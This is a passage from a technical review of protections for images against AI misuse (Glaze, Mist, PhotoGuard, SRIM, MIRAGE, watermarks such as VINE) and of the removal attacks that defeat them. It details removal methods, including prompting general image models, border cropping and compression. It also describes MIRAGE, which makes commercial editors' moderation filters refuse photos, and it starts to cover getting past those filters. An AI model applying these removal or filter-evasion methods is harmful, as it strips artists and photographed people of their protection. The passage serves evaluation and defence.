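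Even a well-designed key would not stop every attacker. Someone who found the original and protected versions of several works by the same artist could learn how that artist's key behaves. BridgePure needed only 5 to 10 such pairs to defeat Glaze 2.1. TS-LFO and noisy upscaling don't rely on examples from the tool, so a key wouldn't affect them directly.

Keeping the code closed has a similar limit, because LightShed, like BridgePure, needs only the program's output. Restricting access to the program would be a stronger barrier. The Glaze team also runs WebGlaze, an invitation-only web service for artists who don't use generative AI. If a tool were available only through such a service, its developers could limit how many pictures each account processed and look for suspicious use. But a limit low enough to stop an attacker who needs ten pairs would be too low for the many artists who want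 to protect more than ten works. Anyone can already download Glaze and Nightshade, so a restriction would come too late for the current versions.

LightShed's developers restrict access to its code. According to the project's website, researchers can request the code by email and may use it only for research. This makes misuse less convenient, though a skilled attacker could build a similar remover from the published paper.

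Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, sees the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses" with artists and other researchers. The team described LightShed as an awareness effort and said it had followed responsible disclosure rules, according to Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, a summary of an article in The Register. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that Nightshade and Glaze offer "only a false sense of protection". That is a fair warning to artists who rely on Nightshade against a company with a trained detector, but it is too broad to cover every attacker, since many people who copy an artist's style may never use a remover.

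Glaze's website still lists only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks. In November 2026, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* offered version 2.2 and advertised its support for newer graphics cards. The last update described there as a response to an attack is version 2.1, from 2024.

In its reply to the noisy upscaling paper, the Glaze team compared its tools to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers eventually get around them. It expects to keep improving the tools and expects artists to protect their work again after each update. But attackers can also use each public update to generate new training examples for a remover like LightShed.

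## General image models used as removers

LightShed's developers had to train it on the output of the tools it attacks. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, from February 2026, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to train anything. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image-to-image models, built for tasks like restyling or retouching photos rather than removing protection, with a short request to clean up the picture.

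### Why a general model removes perturbations

Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses a protected portrait of 512 × 512 pixels into a latent with 48 times fewer numbers. The latent keeps the face, hair and lighting but loses some of the faint variation between pixels, including part of the perturbation. The model then adds noise and redraws the picture from what it has learned about clean images, much as in noisy upscaling. There must be enough noise to remove the rest of the perturbation, but not so much that the portrait starts to look like someone else.

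Pleimling and colleagues think the compression matters, because their models usually did better than DiffPure, which works directly on pixels. But DiffPure's diffusion models are also older and were trained on much narrower collections of pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

Compression can also work against the attacker if the defender computed the perturbation using the same encoder. Zhao and colleagues found that IMPRESS, which relies on Stable Diffusion's encoder, sometimes led to worse edits than no purification. Their own purifier, which has a different architecture, raised the PSNR of edits to photos protected with AdvPaint from 13.8 to 19.4 decibels, compared with 19.6 for unprotected photos.

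### Eight case studies

Pleimling and colleagues tested six protections. Two of them, UnGANable and Mist, are cloaks that disrupt misuse. The other four, SIREN, VINE, PRC and Tree-Ring, are hidden marks that make an image traceable but don't stop a model from using it. All six work only if a faint signal survives the attacker's changes to the file.

Four of the eight case studies measured how well general models removed UnGANable, SIREN, VINE and PRC. The other four compared general models with specialised attacks: INSIGHT, noisy upscaling and LightShed on Mist, and UnMarker on Tree-Ring. The team used four open-weight models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1) and one commercial model, the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they used on only some of the pictures to save money.

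**UnGANable** (2023) is a cloak that protects photos of faces from manipulation with a GAN, an older type of image generator. To alter a face, the manipulator first looks for the latent that makes the GAN reproduce it, then changes that latent, for example to add a smile. UnGANable perturbs the photo so that the search ends at a latent for someone else's face.

The team started with 500 computer-generated faces and kept only those that UnGANable protected, so by design no reconstruction matched the right person before removal. At a perturbation limit of about 15/255, the published percentages fit a set of 234 faces, which would mean that UnGANable had already failed on more than half of the 500. After Stable Diffusion 3 processed the faces, 77.8% of the reconstructions matched. GPT-4o then recovered about two of the faces that Stable Diffusion 3 had missed.

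However, UnGANable was already a weak protection. Slight blurring alone reached 63.3%, about 15 percentage points less than the general model.

SIREN lets an artist add a faint "coating" to their images that an image generator learns during fine-tuning and reproduces in its output. The artist can later test that output for the coating and show that someone trained the generator on their work.

In the experiment, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 819 coated pictures of Pokémon and generated 1,000 new ones. A statistical test on random samples of 30 generated pictures detected the coating every time. When FLUX cleaned the training pictures first, the test detected the coating only 1.6% of the time. With Regen-VAE, a specialised attack that SIREN's developers had identified as the most effective, the detection rate was still 59.1%. Cleaning with FLUX also barely reduced the quality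 of the generated pictures, by a measure similar to FID.

**Mist.** INSIGHT, a specialised attack from 2024, starts with a photograph of the protected image. A camera captures roughly what a person sees, so the photograph keeps the picture and loses most of the perturbation. INSIGHT then adjusts the protected image until a diffusion model represents it much as it represents the photograph.

The team tested INSIGHT and FLUX on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results, and used CLIP to classify the style of 1,000 generated pictures. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style in the top three out of 40 for 1.3% of pictures when neither remover was used, 48.2% with INSIGHT and 74.6% with FLUX.

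These numbers exaggerate the success. Even after FLUX, CLIP's top prediction was correct for only 4.1% of pictures. The team also didn't fine-tune a model on unprotected paintings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the style FLUX restored. Van Gogh is a poor choice because the base model has already learned famous painters' styles, an objection Glaze's developers raised in the dispute over IMPRESS. INSIGHT's developers could not supply a larger set of pictures.

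### The user study

Pleimling and colleagues switched from paintings to photos of cats for the comparison with LightShed and noisy upscaling. They protected 100 photos with Mist, used Textual Inversion to teach a model the subject from groups of five, and asked people to compare the cats it generated. Fifteen people compared pictures generated after training on unprotected photos with those generated after training on protected or cleaned ones. Six others compared GPT-4o's results directly with those of the two specialised attacks. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict was used.

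| Treatment of the Mist-protected photos | Pairs in which the unprotected version looked less noisy | Pairs in which it looked more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| LightShed | 94% | 90% |
| Noisy upscaling | 100% | 85% |
| FLUX | 95% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 18% |

GPT-4o did best by a wide margin. In the direct comparison, people found its cats more realistic than LightShed's in 94% of pairs and noisy upscaling's in 95%.

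The first row shows that the study is less useful than it seems. Without any removal, Mist made the generated cats noisier, but people found them about as realistic as the unprotected ones. Mist had not stopped the model from learning what a cat looks like, so there was little protection to remove apart from the noise, most of which FLUX left in place.

LightShed made the results worse, which is surprising because its training included Mist. Image size may be part of the reason, since the team reduced LightShed's output from 512 to 256 pixels a side to fit this test. The result is fair evidence that a trained remover can fail outside its training conditions, but it doesn't show how LightShed performs on full-size art. Each row is also based on at most 20 pairs.

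Cat images made from photos that GPT-4o had redrawn were better than even those made from unprotected photos, because GPT-4o improves a picture as it redraws it. This helps someone who wants attractive cats, but redrawing may lose a particular artist's brushwork or a particular person's likeness, and the study didn't test whether it does.

General models did not beat every specialised attack. When both attacks also cropped the picture by 10%, the detector still found the Tree-Ring watermark in 56% of pictures after GPT-4o, but in only 18% after the stronger version of UnMarker, a specialised attack. Without cropping, GPT-4o did better, and the detector found the watermark in 68% of its pictures compared with 90% for UnMarker.

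### How much the attacker has to know

The attack needs no knowledge of the protection, but the published results rely on some feedback about what worked. For each of the four removal tests, Pleimling and colleagues tried eight instructions and reported the best one. They also adjusted how heavily the models reworked the pictures separately for each protection.

On UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 3 matched between 64% and 78% of faces depending on the instruction, with an average of 69%. SDXL matched 74.8% with no instruction and 63.7% with the chosen one. Without an instruction, it also beat a version of SDXL that the team had fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of protected and unprotected faces, which matched 69.7%. The instruction mattered far more for SIREN, where FLUX left the coating traceable 1.6% of the time with an instruction and 47.2% without one.

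Whether an attacker can make the same choices depends on the protection. Someone trying to get past a cloak can see whether the fake or imitation works and try again if it doesn't. Bimal Viswanath, one of the researchers, stresses this advantage in UT San Antonio's *New study warns that everyday AI tools are defeating state-of-the-art image protections*. But someone removing a SIREN coating can't check the result without the artist's detector, so they would have to rework the pictures more heavily than necessary or risk leaving a trace.

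### Do more capable models remove more?

Pleimling and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protection. The table shows four of the protections, along with the PSNR of the PRC pictures before and after processing, which measures how closely each model kept to the original.

| Model | Parameters | UnGANable: faces matched | SIREN: traced | VINE: detected | PRC: detected | PRC: PSNR |
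|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9 billion | 63.3% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 87.8% | 23.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | 77.8% | 0.1% | 81.7% | 26.2% | 25.6 |
| SDXL | 6.6 billion | 63.7% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% | 24.0 |
| FLUX.1 | 12 billion | 76.1% | 1.6% | 87.8% | 25.8% | 28.0 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest and smallest model, was the weakest remover throughout. Among the others, size had little to do with performance. FLUX, the largest, was not the best on any of the four, while SDXL, from 2023, removed the most on three.

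SDXL also changed the pictures more. When FLUX reworked the PRC pictures more heavily, detection fell to 0.2% with a PSNR of 25.9 decibels, so FLUX matched SDXL's removal and stayed closer to the original. Both models also reduced SIREN tracing to zero, FLUX at 26.2 decibels and SDXL at 22.0. A better model seems to give the attacker a better picture for the same amount of removal, which may matter more than the removal rate itself.

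An independent test from September 2026 complicates the trend, because newer models copied photos more faithfully and preserved more of the watermark along with them. In *One Prompt Is Enough*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) marked 100 photos with each of three watermarks and ran them through six commercial models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT Image and three of Google's Nano Banana, producing 1,800 pictures. They measured the share of the hidden message's bits that the watermark's decoder got wrong, where 50% is no better than guessing. The average error rate fell from 48% to 41% between the oldest and newest GPT Image, and from 33% to 27% between the oldest and newest Nano Banana. Over the same versions, PSNR, which measures how closely the output matches the photo, rose from 14.0 to 17.0 decibels for GPT Image and from 20.5 to 30.3 for Nano Banana.

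One of the three watermarks, an older method called DwtDct, was an exception. Its error rate stayed at about 41% in every Google model, even the most faithful one, so a picture can look almost unchanged and still lose its watermark. A minimal request that didn't mention hidden information disrupted DwtDct about as much as a detailed one. Yang and colleagues didn't test cloaks, so it is unclear whether more faithful editors also preserve cloaks.

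If they do, it will not help owners much, because attackers can keep using whichever older open-weight model removes the most.

For pictures already online, it also matters whether the model came out before the protection. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, before UnGANable, and did about as well against that cloak as blurring did. It also reduced SIREN's tracing to 14.7%, although SIREN appeared only in 2025. Both protections therefore had a lifetime close to zero from the start against anyone who thought of using a general model. Later models mostly brought higher success and less damage. VINE is closer to a protection that could expire, because none of the four models defeated it by redrawing the picture. SDXL came nearest, so an owner can't count on the next model failing too.

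### Protection that anticipates removal

A defender can run the same models as the attacker, so an obvious response is to compute the perturbation with the remover already in the loop. For UnGANable, Pleimling and colleagues changed the optimisation to

maximise L(F(D(x̂)), F(x)) subject to |D(x̂) − x| < ε

where x is the photo, x̂ the cloaked version, D the general model that removes perturbations, F a network that extracts features and L the distance between two sets of features. The cloak should now shift the features that remain after removal.

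They tried this on 17 faces whose original cloaks SDXL had removed, and SDXL defeated the new cloaks on 14 of them. The distance L normally grows with every step, but here it stopped growing after four steps and stayed small, probably because SDXL erased most of what each step had added. The team appears to have run SDXL between steps without calculating how each pixel change would pass through it. Without that information, an optimiser can't easily find changes that survive.

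The attempt to make a durable coating with SIREN failed completely, and tracing fell from 99.1% to zero. But the team tested the new coating with a detector trained on the ordinary one. A detector trained together with the new coating might have recognised it, so this result is weak evidence on whether a durable coating is possible. Making one does seem difficult, because the training records show that the coating became fainter as training went on but no easier to detect.

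Two quick attempts, one of them on 17 pictures, are not enough to show that removal-aware protection is impossible. The approach does work against simpler processing. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), which protects photos against editing with FLUX.2, computes its perturbation over many randomly cropped, resized and compressed versions of each photo. This restored much of the protection that such processing had removed, but the diffusion purifier GridPure remained much harder to withstand.

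Cropping and compression change a picture in limited ways that an optimiser can average over when designing a perturbation. A diffusion model instead adds fresh noise each time and then rebuilds the picture to resemble natural images. To survive this, a perturbation probably has to look like part of the picture, and such a change is harder to hide from people. In November 2026, Kang and colleagues still listed protection that resists strong purification as an open problem.

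### Hiding the signal in coarse structure

VINE, a watermark from 2025, is the best evidence that a hidden signal can survive a general model. Redrawing mostly replaces fine detail, so VINE puts its signal in the broad, gradual variations of a picture. When Pleimling and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pictures, the detector still recognised 87.8% after FLUX redrew them and more than 97% after every older regeneration attack they tried.

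The researchers then noticed faint marks along the edges of VINE pictures. They cropped 0.7% of each picture, a strip of one or two pixels from every side, and enlarged the rest to the original size. Detection fell to 6.6%. The signal was coarse, but VINE had concentrated it at the border, where an attacker can crop it out without losing important content.

*WaTeRFlow* (2025), which tests whether a picture's watermark can still be read from a video generated from that picture, had reported the same weakness two months earlier. It found that VINE adds strong noise along the border and that a central crop leaves the watermark almost unrecoverable. Enlarging the cropped image may also contribute to the loss. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) examined a watermark built into a generator's latent. Cropping a thin border and filling the gap with black caused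 errors of about 16.7%, while cropping and enlarging caused errors close to 50%, because enlarging shifts everything that remains and scrambles the latent.

*Made to Measure* (2026) describes a later system that partly fixes this by embedding VINE's message three times, in the whole picture and in two smaller areas around its centre. If someone cuts off the border, an inner copy remains. The decoder then tries up to 133 possible crops until it finds a readable message. It recovered the message even when cropping left only half the picture's area, though the search covers only the kinds of cropping its designers anticipated.

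A watermark's owner runs the decoder and can have it search as many crops as necessary. A cloak can't rely on such a search, because it has to work by itself inside the attacker's model, on whichever version of the picture the attacker feeds in. Pleimling and colleagues recommend coarse structure as a direction for future protections, but they tested it only on a watermark. A cloak would have to spread its signal across the whole picture and still disrupt the model, with changes broad enough to survive redrawing and too faint for people to notice.

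## Editing protections under unexpected editors and resized images

A protection against editing has to survive ordinary use as well as deliberate removal. Someone who edits a protected photo may never know about the protection. They open the file in their usual app, perhaps after a website has shrunk and compressed it, and ask for a new background.

### How PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard make an edit fail

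PhotoGuard perturbs a photo so that an AI editor's encoder, or its whole editing process, processes it like a plain grey image. Salman and colleagues wanted to make convincing fakes harder to produce, not impossible, since a skilled person could already make one in Photoshop. They computed and tested their perturbations on the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the edits they disrupted came from an editor the defender had anticipated.

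Many fakes rely on inpainting, in which the user draws a mask around the part of the photo to keep, such as a face, and the model generates the rest. The model doesn't use anything outside the mask, including any perturbation there. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a protection designed for this case.

They noticed that inpainting models work in an unusual order. An ordinary diffusion model begins with rough outlines and adds detail later, but an inpainting model has learned to copy the part it must keep, so a detailed face appears after the first denoising step. DiffusionGuard attacks only that step:

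maximise ‖ε_θ(x_T, T, M, x + δ)‖², while keeping every pixel change within the limit

where x_T is the random noise the model starts from, T is the first step, M is the mask and ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction of the noise. If the prediction is far too large, the first step goes wrong and the later ones build on the mistake. The defender can't know which mask a stranger will draw, so the tool keeps shrinking the mask's outline by random amounts during the optimisation.

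Choi and colleagues tested this on 42 pictures, 32 of them celebrity portraits, combining each picture with five masks and ten instructions for a total of 2,100 editing tasks. The protection tools had access to only one of the five masks. One score uses CLIP to measure how well the change in the picture matches the change described in the instruction.

| Protection | Score with the seen mask | Score with unseen masks |
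|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| DiffusionGuard | 19.0 | 21.8 |

PhotoGuard lost about 70% of its effect and DiffusionGuard lost 55% when the user drew a different mask around the same face. Nothing else changed, and the editing model was still the one the defender had used.

PSNR overstated how well AdvDM protected pictures. With the unseen masks, edits of pictures protected with AdvDM differed from the normal edits almost as much as edits of pictures protected with DiffusionGuard did, at 13.4 and 13.2 decibels (lower means more different). But the AdvDM edits followed the instruction as well as edits of unprotected pictures did, so AdvDM changed the fakes without preventing them.

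### The same editor, another editor, and purification first

In March 2026, Zhao and colleagues used the same 2,100 tasks to test six protections, including SDS, from Xue and colleagues' work on score distillation. They computed every perturbation against the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a limit of 16/255. They compared attackers who edit with the model the defender used, attackers who use a different editor, and attackers who purify the picture before editing it.

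The table compares each edit with the same edit of the original picture. Higher PSNR and lower FID are better for the attacker. The last three columns are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the purifier is EditorClean.

| Protection | PSNR, version 1.5 | PSNR, version 2.0 | PSNR, purified | FID, not purified | FID, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 69.9 | 33.9 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 14.2 | 17.9 | 71.8 | 29.9 |
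| AdvDM | 15.7 | 15.1 | 18.5 | 60.4 | 24.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 15.7 | 19.1 | 42.6 | 22.2 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 15.3 | 19.3 | 53.5 | 19.9 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 78.8 | 21.1 |
| None | – | – | 19.6 | – | 19.3 |

Switching to Stable Diffusion 2.0 made little difference. By PSNR, four of the six protections disrupted that model slightly more than the one they were made for. The two versions are closely related and probably have the same or nearly the same encoder, so this is a mild test of an unexpected editor.

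Zhao and colleagues also tried five less closely related editors, among them Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit and ChatGPT-4o, and report that all of them edited protected pictures about as well as clean ones. This test is closer to what a stranger would do, but the evidence is two example pictures, a kitten and a cartoon girl, with no scores. When the team recomputed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist against Step1X-Edit, all three distorted its edits, so that editor is not immune to perturbations in general.

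Purification had a much larger effect than the change of version. EditorClean raised PSNR by roughly 3 to 6 decibels and lowered FID by about 50% to 70%. Zhao and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with random noise added, none of them protected. EditorClean also changes clean pictures a little, so the fair target is the 19.6 decibels in the last row. DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint and SDS pictures came within half a decibel of that, and PhotoGuard pictures stayed 2 decibels below it. Adding more noise before purification raised the PhotoGuard result to 18.3 decibels. The team was not trying to build the strongest possible attack, and an attacker who tuned the purifier to each protection would probably get better results than those in the table.

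JPEG compression can happen without an attacker, since many websites compress uploads. It raised the PSNR by 3.1 decibels for DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, but by only 0.6 for AdvDM. At the lower limit of 8/255, compression restored edits of DiffusionGuard pictures better than EditorClean did (20.3 decibels compared with 19.4). An owner who chooses the weaker setting to keep a photo looking good may therefore lose most of the protection on upload.

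### Why a failed transfer can erase the perturbation

General image models remove perturbations by redrawing the picture, and an ordinary editor can do the same if the perturbation doesn't disturb it. Suppose the owner computed the perturbation on editor A and a stranger opens the photo in editor B. B encodes the photo into nearly the same latent as it would the unprotected original, then generates every pixel anew from that latent. The new file holds little of the pattern meant to disrupt A, so the stranger can edit it freely in A.

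A stranger could remove the perturbation without meaning to, simply by asking an editor it doesn't disrupt to brighten the photo. But if the editor pastes the kept part of the original file back into its output, the perturbation remains in that part.

Protection depends on whether the perturbation disturbs the particular model that redraws the picture. Even a model similar to the one the perturbation targeted can weaken the protection. Step1X-Edit and EditorClean are both diffusion transformers, a newer design than Stable Diffusion's, yet EditorClean reduced the FID for pictures protected against Step1X-Edit from 118–126 to 52–57.

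### What shrinking does to a perturbation

The photos in these tests were small, but phone photos often have 12 megapixels or more, and the editor shrinks them before encoding. If the editor divides the width and height by 4, each new pixel is roughly the average of 16 old ones. If the perturbation moved each of those 16 values up or down by 4 levels in a fine, irregular pattern, most of the changes would cancel, and the average would typically move by only about 1 level.

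Guo and colleagues measured how much protection is lost when an editor shrinks 2-megapixel photos. They used LPIPS to compare edits of the protected and clean versions of each photo, where a higher score is better for the defender. A perturbation computed at full size scored 0.157 when the editor didn't shrink the photo, 0.077 when it halved the width and height, and 0.044 when it divided them by 3.

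The owner could instead compute the perturbation on a smaller copy and enlarge it to fit the photo. The coarser pattern survives some shrinking, but it works best near one size and weakens as the editor's working size moves away from it. Another common remedy is to maximise the perturbation's average effect over many random sizes. Improvements in the middle of the range count most often towards that average, so the protection is weaker at the largest and smallest sizes.

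Guo and colleagues prove a limit on what any perturbation can do across a range of shrink factors s:

min over s of ρ_s ≤ C / ln(s_max / s_min)

ρ_s is the squared disturbance of the latent at factor s, as a share of the most that a perturbation of the same strength could achieve if it only had to work at that factor. C is larger for encoders that respond to a wider range of patterns, from coarse to fine. A perturbation that spreads its strength evenly over the relevant levels of coarseness also has a guaranteed minimum, which shrinks at a similar logarithmic rate. An owner can thus protect a photo at every size at once, though not at full strength.

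For editors that work at between 0.25 and 4.2 megapixels, s_max / s_min is about 4.1 for any photo size, and its logarithm is 1.4. If future editors doubled that ratio, the logarithm would rise to 2.1 and the limit would fall by a third. The theorem assumes that the encoder responds in proportion to small changes and that only a pattern's coarseness matters, not its direction. It applies to the latent, not the finished edit, and shrinking is the only processing it covers.

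### Worst-case scores on FLUX.2

SRIM, the protection that Guo and colleagues built on this analysis, uses several test sizes spread over the range, six for a 12-megapixel photo. It keeps a running estimate of how strongly the perturbation disturbs the latent at each size. Each optimisation step works on one size, usually one where the effect is currently weak.

The test used 160 photos with a median size of 11.3 megapixels, a perturbation limit of 4/255, and two editing instructions, one to turn the photo into a watercolour and one to make it snowy winter. The table shows the LPIPS between edits at whichever shrink factor was worst for the defender. The published protections are the encoder attacks PhotoGuard, Mist and PCA.

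| Protection | FLUX.2-klein 4B | FLUX.2-klein 9B | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published one, computed at one megapixel | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.072 (only PCA tested) |
| Best published one, averaged over sizes | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| SRIM's objective, averaged over sizes | 0.382 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.450 | 0.386 |

The third row shows that SRIM's focus on the weakest size explains only part of its lead. Much of the lead comes from a different objective, which pushes the latent as far as possible from its original value instead of towards a chosen target. That objective was no better than the published ones when the team computed it at one megapixel, scoring 0.075 on the smallest editor, so it helps only when combined with several sizes.

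LPIPS has no fixed value at which a fake stops being convincing. In the example pictures, edits of photos with published protections look close to the unprotected edit, while SRIM visibly disrupts the scene. A score below 0.1 therefore probably means that the forger gets roughly the picture they asked for. A score around 0.4 means a clearly different picture, though the forger may still be able to use it. Guo and colleagues had no human judges, and neither instruction was a typical abusive edit, such as putting a person in a compromising scene. They also averaged over all photos before choosing the worst shrink factor, so some photos must have been less protected than the table suggests.

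SRIM's perturbations are also easier to see. The LPIPS between protected and original photos was 0.207 for SRIM at one megapixel and 0.153 for Mist averaged over image sizes. SRIM still had the advantage at equal visibility, where its worst score was 0.341 and the best published protection's was 0.159.

The tests didn't include an adaptive attacker, but they did include simple processing of the shrunken photo, using 40 of the photos and the smallest FLUX.2 editor. Slight blurring lowered SRIM's worst score on this set from 0.398 to 0.284, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.150, about the level of the published protections without compression. Adding noise and then compressing the photo lowered SRIM's worst score to 0.077 and Mist's to 0.070. A website would normally compress the photo before an editor shrinks it. A coarse perturbation may survive that order better, but the experiment didn't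 test it.

Encoding and decoding the photo with FLUX.2's own encoder and decoder left SRIM's score at 0.400. This fits the explanation that encoding and decoding erases perturbations when they don't transfer to the encoder being used. SRIM does disturb FLUX.2's encoder, so the decoded picture still carries the disturbance. Guo and colleagues did not test a purifier based on a different generative model, the kind that had worked very well for Zhao and colleagues.

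### DCT-Shield and JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. If the step size is 10, a strength of 21 becomes 20. A perturbation that raises the strength from 21 to 24 has no effect, because 24 also becomes 20.

Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, avoid this by changing the rounded numbers themselves. The tool compresses the photo, moves the stored values by up to one step and decompresses the result:

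minimise ‖E(D(α + δ))‖ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 1

where α holds the rounded values, counted in steps, D is JPEG decompression and E is the editor's encoder. In the example, 2 steps can become 3, so the strength is now 30 and rounding no longer cancels the change. The owner chooses the JPEG quality in advance. Later compression at a higher quality uses finer steps and mostly preserves the perturbation, while lower quality can still remove it.

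When protected images were not processed further, DCT-Shield disrupted the editor InstructPix2Pix about as much as PhotoGuard did, with an LPIPS of 0.684 versus 0.679. Human judges found its changes slightly less noticeable. After compression at quality levels from 65 to 95, it kept more of its effect than PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM or SDS. It also did better after cropping and enlarging, and on two of three measures after AdvClean, a filter that smooths away fine patterns.

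Bala and colleagues tested DCT-Shield on 512 × 512 pixel images. Shrinking a large photo merges neighbouring blocks, so the rounded values that DCT-Shield changed no longer exist in the copy the editor receives. The cropping test only enlarged what remained of the picture, which is much gentler than shrinking. They also scored each kind of processing separately, although a stranger can try several in turn.

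### The best of several removers

Separate scores can make a protection look safer than it is. Imagine two photos and two removers. After compression, the edits score 0.1 for the first photo and 0.5 for the second, and after upscaling they score 0.5 and 0.1. Each remover averages 0.3, but an attacker who tries both gets 0.1 on both photos. The relevant score for a photo is therefore

min over a of d(F(a(x + δ)), F(x))

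where a is any remover on the attacker's list, F is the editor and d measures how much two edits differ. The minimum is the right choice because the owner commits to one perturbation, while the attacker needs only one good result and can see which attempt worked. Any list of removers is incomplete, and a longer one can only lower the score.

*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tests protections against seven removers, including JPEG compression, noisy upscaling, IMPRESS and three diffusion purifiers, and scores each protection on the result closest to the clean edit. This slightly favours the attacker, because a real attacker doesn't have the clean edit and would need to judge the results by eye.

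BlurGuard starts from the observation that most perturbations add far more fine detail than natural pictures contain. A purifier that replaces an image with the most natural similar one tends to remove that excess. BlurGuard blurs the perturbation but not the photo, by a different amount in each region, such as a dog or the grass around it. It chooses the amounts so that the protected photo has nearly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the original, then computes the perturbation with PhotoGuard's encoder attack.

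The table shows the FID between Stable Diffusion 1.4 edits of protected and unprotected pictures, for 80 pictures and a perturbation limit of 16/255. A higher FID is better for the defender.

| Protection | Before removal | After the best remover | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

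The 93% is impressive mainly because BlurGuard started with a weaker effect than the older protections, which disrupted this editor more when no one tried to remove them. After removal, BlurGuard's FID was about 10% higher than AdvDM's, and its perturbations were much less visible.

BlurGuard had a clearer lead in inpainting, where its LPIPS after the best remover was 0.45, compared with 0.34 for the next best protection. Blurring also helped other protections. When Kim and colleagues added it to Mist, the FID after removal rose from 91 to 138. But at half the perturbation limit, BlurGuard and AdvDM were almost equal, with FIDs of 84 and 83.

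An unexpected editor also reduced BlurGuard's advantage. When the team computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and edited the pictures with FLUX.1-dev, BlurGuard's FID after removal was 74 and PhotoGuard's was 73. BlurGuard was well ahead on smaller pictures, which the team tested down to 128 × 128 pixels. The usual problem, however, is that an editor shrinks a photo of many megapixels.

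None of the seven removers was trained on BlurGuard's output. BlurGuard's code is public, so an attacker could generate unlimited pairs of protected and unprotected images and train a remover on them, as LightShed did with Nightshade.

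## Protections that work through the model provider

OpenAI, Google and xAI run their image editors on their own servers, so users must upload the photo they want to edit and can't inspect or retrain the model. The company can check every photo before editing it, so an image owner may be able to block an edit without disrupting the image generator. The owner can try to trigger a check the company already runs, or the company can add one for protected images.

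### MIRAGE and the moderation filter

Hosted editors usually have a moderation filter, a classifier that looks for prohibited content such as pornography or graphic violence. If the filter finds any in the uploaded photo, the service refuses the request. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this filter to protect photos. Its perturbation makes the filter classify an ordinary photo as sexually explicit, so the service refuses to edit it, however harmless the instruction.

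The owner has no access to the companies' filters, so MIRAGE uses eight public models as surrogates. Most are encoders like CLIP, which give similar embeddings to pictures and texts with similar meanings, and one is an open moderation model. For the encoders, MIRAGE solves

maximise Σᵢ φᵢ(x + δ, T) subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

where T is a small set of explicit pictures and descriptions, and φᵢ is the average similarity between encoder i's embedding of the photo and its embeddings of T. For the moderation model, MIRAGE raises the score for unsafe content. The optimisation works on a shrunken copy of the whole photo and on random patches at full size. Adding the patches raised the share of photos that xAI's Grok refused from 17% to 75% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

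In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested 148 pictures on three commercial editors, with perturbations limited to 16/255. They computed the earlier protections on an open-weight FLUX.2 editor. Those protections are meant to spoil the edit rather than prevent it, so an AI judge decided whether each edit had failed. The table shows the share of pictures that each protection kept safe.

| Protection | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Google) | Grok Imagine (xAI) |
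|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, whole process | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE, designed to transfer between editors | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The earlier protections disrupted the FLUX.2 editor but had little effect on the commercial editors. Even their low scores may overstate their effect, because some of the edits counted as failures were clean pictures that didn't follow the instruction, which can also happen with an unprotected photo.

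MIRAGE probably transfers better because the companies prohibit similar content, so their filters have to recognise the same things even if their image generators have little in common. But the filters are not equally strict about every kind of content. When MIRAGE used violent pictures as the target instead of explicit ones, Grok refused 96% of a smaller set of 48 photos of people, while Gemini refused only 27%.

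With the explicit target, all three services refused every photo in that smaller set at the 16/255 limit. At 8/255, refusal rates were 90% for GPT-Image, 75% for Gemini and 77% for Grok, and at 4/255 they fell to 50%, 17% and 23%. Nasery and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible but acknowledge visible marks at the higher limits, where the protection works best.

### Getting a MIRAGE photo past the filter

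The same 48 photos served to test removal. The table shows how often each service still refused the photo after processing.

| Processing before upload | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
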